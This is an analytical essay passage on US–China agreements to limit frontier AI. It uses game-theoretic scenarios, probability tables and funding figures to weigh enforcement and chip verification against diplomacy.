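Some evidence suggests that people who already accept the danger are waiting for a workable agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Amodo, which builds tools for pacing automated AI development, reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support such tools. These are companies, not governments, and it is easy to say that one would slow down if others did. But more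 warnings would do little to influence an executive or official who is already convinced of the danger.

Persuasion may also become harder. Barnett expects societies to grow more dependent on AI, so restraint would require greater visible sacrifices and could provoke popular opposition. AI companies would also have more money and influence to lobby with. But a serious accident could change opinions faster than any campaign. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that large threats can produce deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. They add that states might still cooperate only if they could verify each other's compliance. Even if an accident created the will for an agreement, the available monitoring would limit what governments could sign.

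### Different games and more developers

Aldana's condition requires both governments to see a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they may not see the same game. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal outcome, while Washington had issued no parallel statement by the time Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. This is a small sign of a difference, and it could reflect different priorities or different habits of announcing things.

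Disagreement between the governments strengthens the case for enforcement more than it weakens it. Suppose each government independently has a 0.3 chance of seeing Deadlock, a 0.4 chance of seeing a Prisoner's Dilemma and a 0.3 chance of seeing a Stag Hunt.

| What the governments see | Chance | What an agreement would need |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sees Deadlock | 51% | Different terms or different beliefs |
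| Both see a Prisoner's Dilemma | 16% | Enforcement against both |
| One sees a Prisoner's Dilemma, the other a Stag Hunt | 24% | Enforcement against the first, which also reassures the second |
| Both see a Stag Hunt | 9% | Reassurance |

Taken literally, Aldana's condition covers only 16 percent of cases, but enforcement is useful in another 24 percent, or 40 percent in total. Reassurance is enough by itself in 9 percent. The two governments have access to much of the same evidence, so their views are probably correlated, which would make mixed cases less common than this. The results also reverse if the probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, with reassurance enough in 36 percent of cases and enforcement useful in 13 percent.

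In the most common case in the table, at least one government prefers a race to the agreement on offer, so neither enforcement nor reassurance would help. An adviser who took that possibility seriously would spend some effort designing better terms, such as less intrusive inspections or a different division of benefits.

A third developer makes an agreement even harder to reach and keep. At present, Barnett argues, the United States and China could plausibly build a regime between them and each bring in its allies. If AI development spreads to more countries, or fewer countries align with either power, negotiators will have more governments to satisfy. At least one member is also more likely to cheat. If each member independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 81 percent with two members but only 59 percent with five.

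Some kinds of verification extend to additional countries more easily than bilateral diplomacy does. The United States and China would have to repeat their talks with each newcomer, whereas inspectors at the few factories that make nearly all advanced chips could track the chips to every buyer. This works only while dangerous models need many chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years at the lower rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the higher rate. Chip tracking would lose its usefulness quickly on any of these estimates, but the range is too wide for planners to know how long it would last.

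### Can preparing for cheating create distrust?

A government that hopes it is in a Stag Hunt might worry that planning penalties will make its rival suspicious. In a Stag Hunt, that suspicion alone could start a race. The Acheson-Lilienthal report left out enforcement for this kind of reason. The Baruch Plan restored it and failed, but the United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about who should disarm first.

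Whether preparation causes alarm probably depends on what a state is preparing. Equipment that monitors both sides equally gives neither much reason to suspect the other, and states need it because they distrust each other. Barnett cites the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons as a precedent. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other. Rivals can also develop the equipment together. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how to advance research on verification that both sides would trust.

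Tools for coercion are more likely to create distrust. A state that secretly prepares to sabotage its rival's data centres looks much like one preparing to attack. Monitoring equipment that can also shut chips down could raise the same fear. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such devices, for example by requiring several parties to approve any use for enforcement. The risk of distrust is therefore a good reason to be careful about funding sabotage or remote shutdown, but a weak reason to hold back shared verification research.

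### Starting before anyone knows the game

On the modest reading, an adviser should identify the game first and then choose. That could take too long, because some of the tools take years to build. Baker and colleagues think states could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation. But they expect that a determined state could get around monitoring devices on or near the chips until after substantial research and development.

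*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government start a dedicated verification project now, so that the methods exist if the United States and China both decide that AI development has become too dangerous. It suggests a defence contract with Nvidia to speed up work on monitoring built into chips, and possible collaboration with similar efforts abroad. Scher and Thiergart add that effective verification could itself help bring about agreements, as it has before. If so, the tools would be useful even to governments that currently see no prospect of a treaty.

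Barnett argues for an early start because a point of no return is hard to recognise. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained it. Some changes would also be almost impossible to reverse. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner has no known way to prove to other states that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips.

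In the allocation example, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, an adviser who knew which game the governments saw would choose enforcement in a Prisoner's Dilemma and diplomacy in a Stag Hunt. The expected gain would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32, compared with 0.26 for choosing enforcement immediately. Suppose it takes two years to learn the game, and each year brings a 10 percent chance that an agreement becomes impossible. The expected gain from waiting then falls to 0.32 × 0.81, or about 0.26, so waiting has no advantage. If the annual chance is higher, waiting is worse than choosing enforcement immediately. The adviser could also begin verification research while trying to learn the game, and change the budget later.

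Diplomacy can take years too, so the argument from timing supports diplomacy as well as enforcement. Barnett warns that a war between the United States and China would make even basic engagement infeasible, and that rebuilding diplomatic channels during it would be extremely hard. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted Trump and Xi to start diplomacy on AI at their September 2026 meeting. It argued that research on controlling AI lacks time more than it lacks chips, energy or capital, and that the two countries could help provide that time.

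### How to divide the effort, and who is paying

Published recommendations mostly combine the different kinds of work. Barnett proposes that governments track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring, follow what AI systems can do and pursue diplomacy. He expects these measures to cost relatively little today, but doesn't rank them or estimate what each would achieve.

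The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours channels for the United States and China to share information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities. It would use official dialogue for this and leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial meetings between experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) urges technical researchers to develop verification and transparency tools and to learn how arms-control experts think. Its model is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world politics.

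The known funding for verification is small. Baker and colleagues cite $4.1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million from Longview, another philanthropic funder, in 2025. The total is about $6 million to $14 million, although other funders and governments may have added more. By comparison, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the UK government announced an extra £120 million, or about $160 million, for its AI Security Institute. (The article gives the sum in euros, but its dollar conversions fit pounds.) The institute mainly evaluates AI models, so little of this money may go to checking an agreement between rivals.

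Some of the same donors also pay for the analysis. Longview is one of several philanthropic funders of the RAND centre that produced the model by Abraham and colleagues, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings. If a few funders pay both for research on which game the rivals are in and for tools that would be needed if one of the answers is right, analysts with other funding should check the assumptions behind the research.

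These sums don't show whether verification deserves more money than diplomacy. A field this small probably has useful unfunded projects, but it may also have too few specialists to spend a much larger budget well. The burden of diplomacy is harder to measure. Meetings and travel are cheap compared with building monitoring equipment, but presidents and senior officials have little time, and any concession they make on AI may leave them worse off in trade or security.
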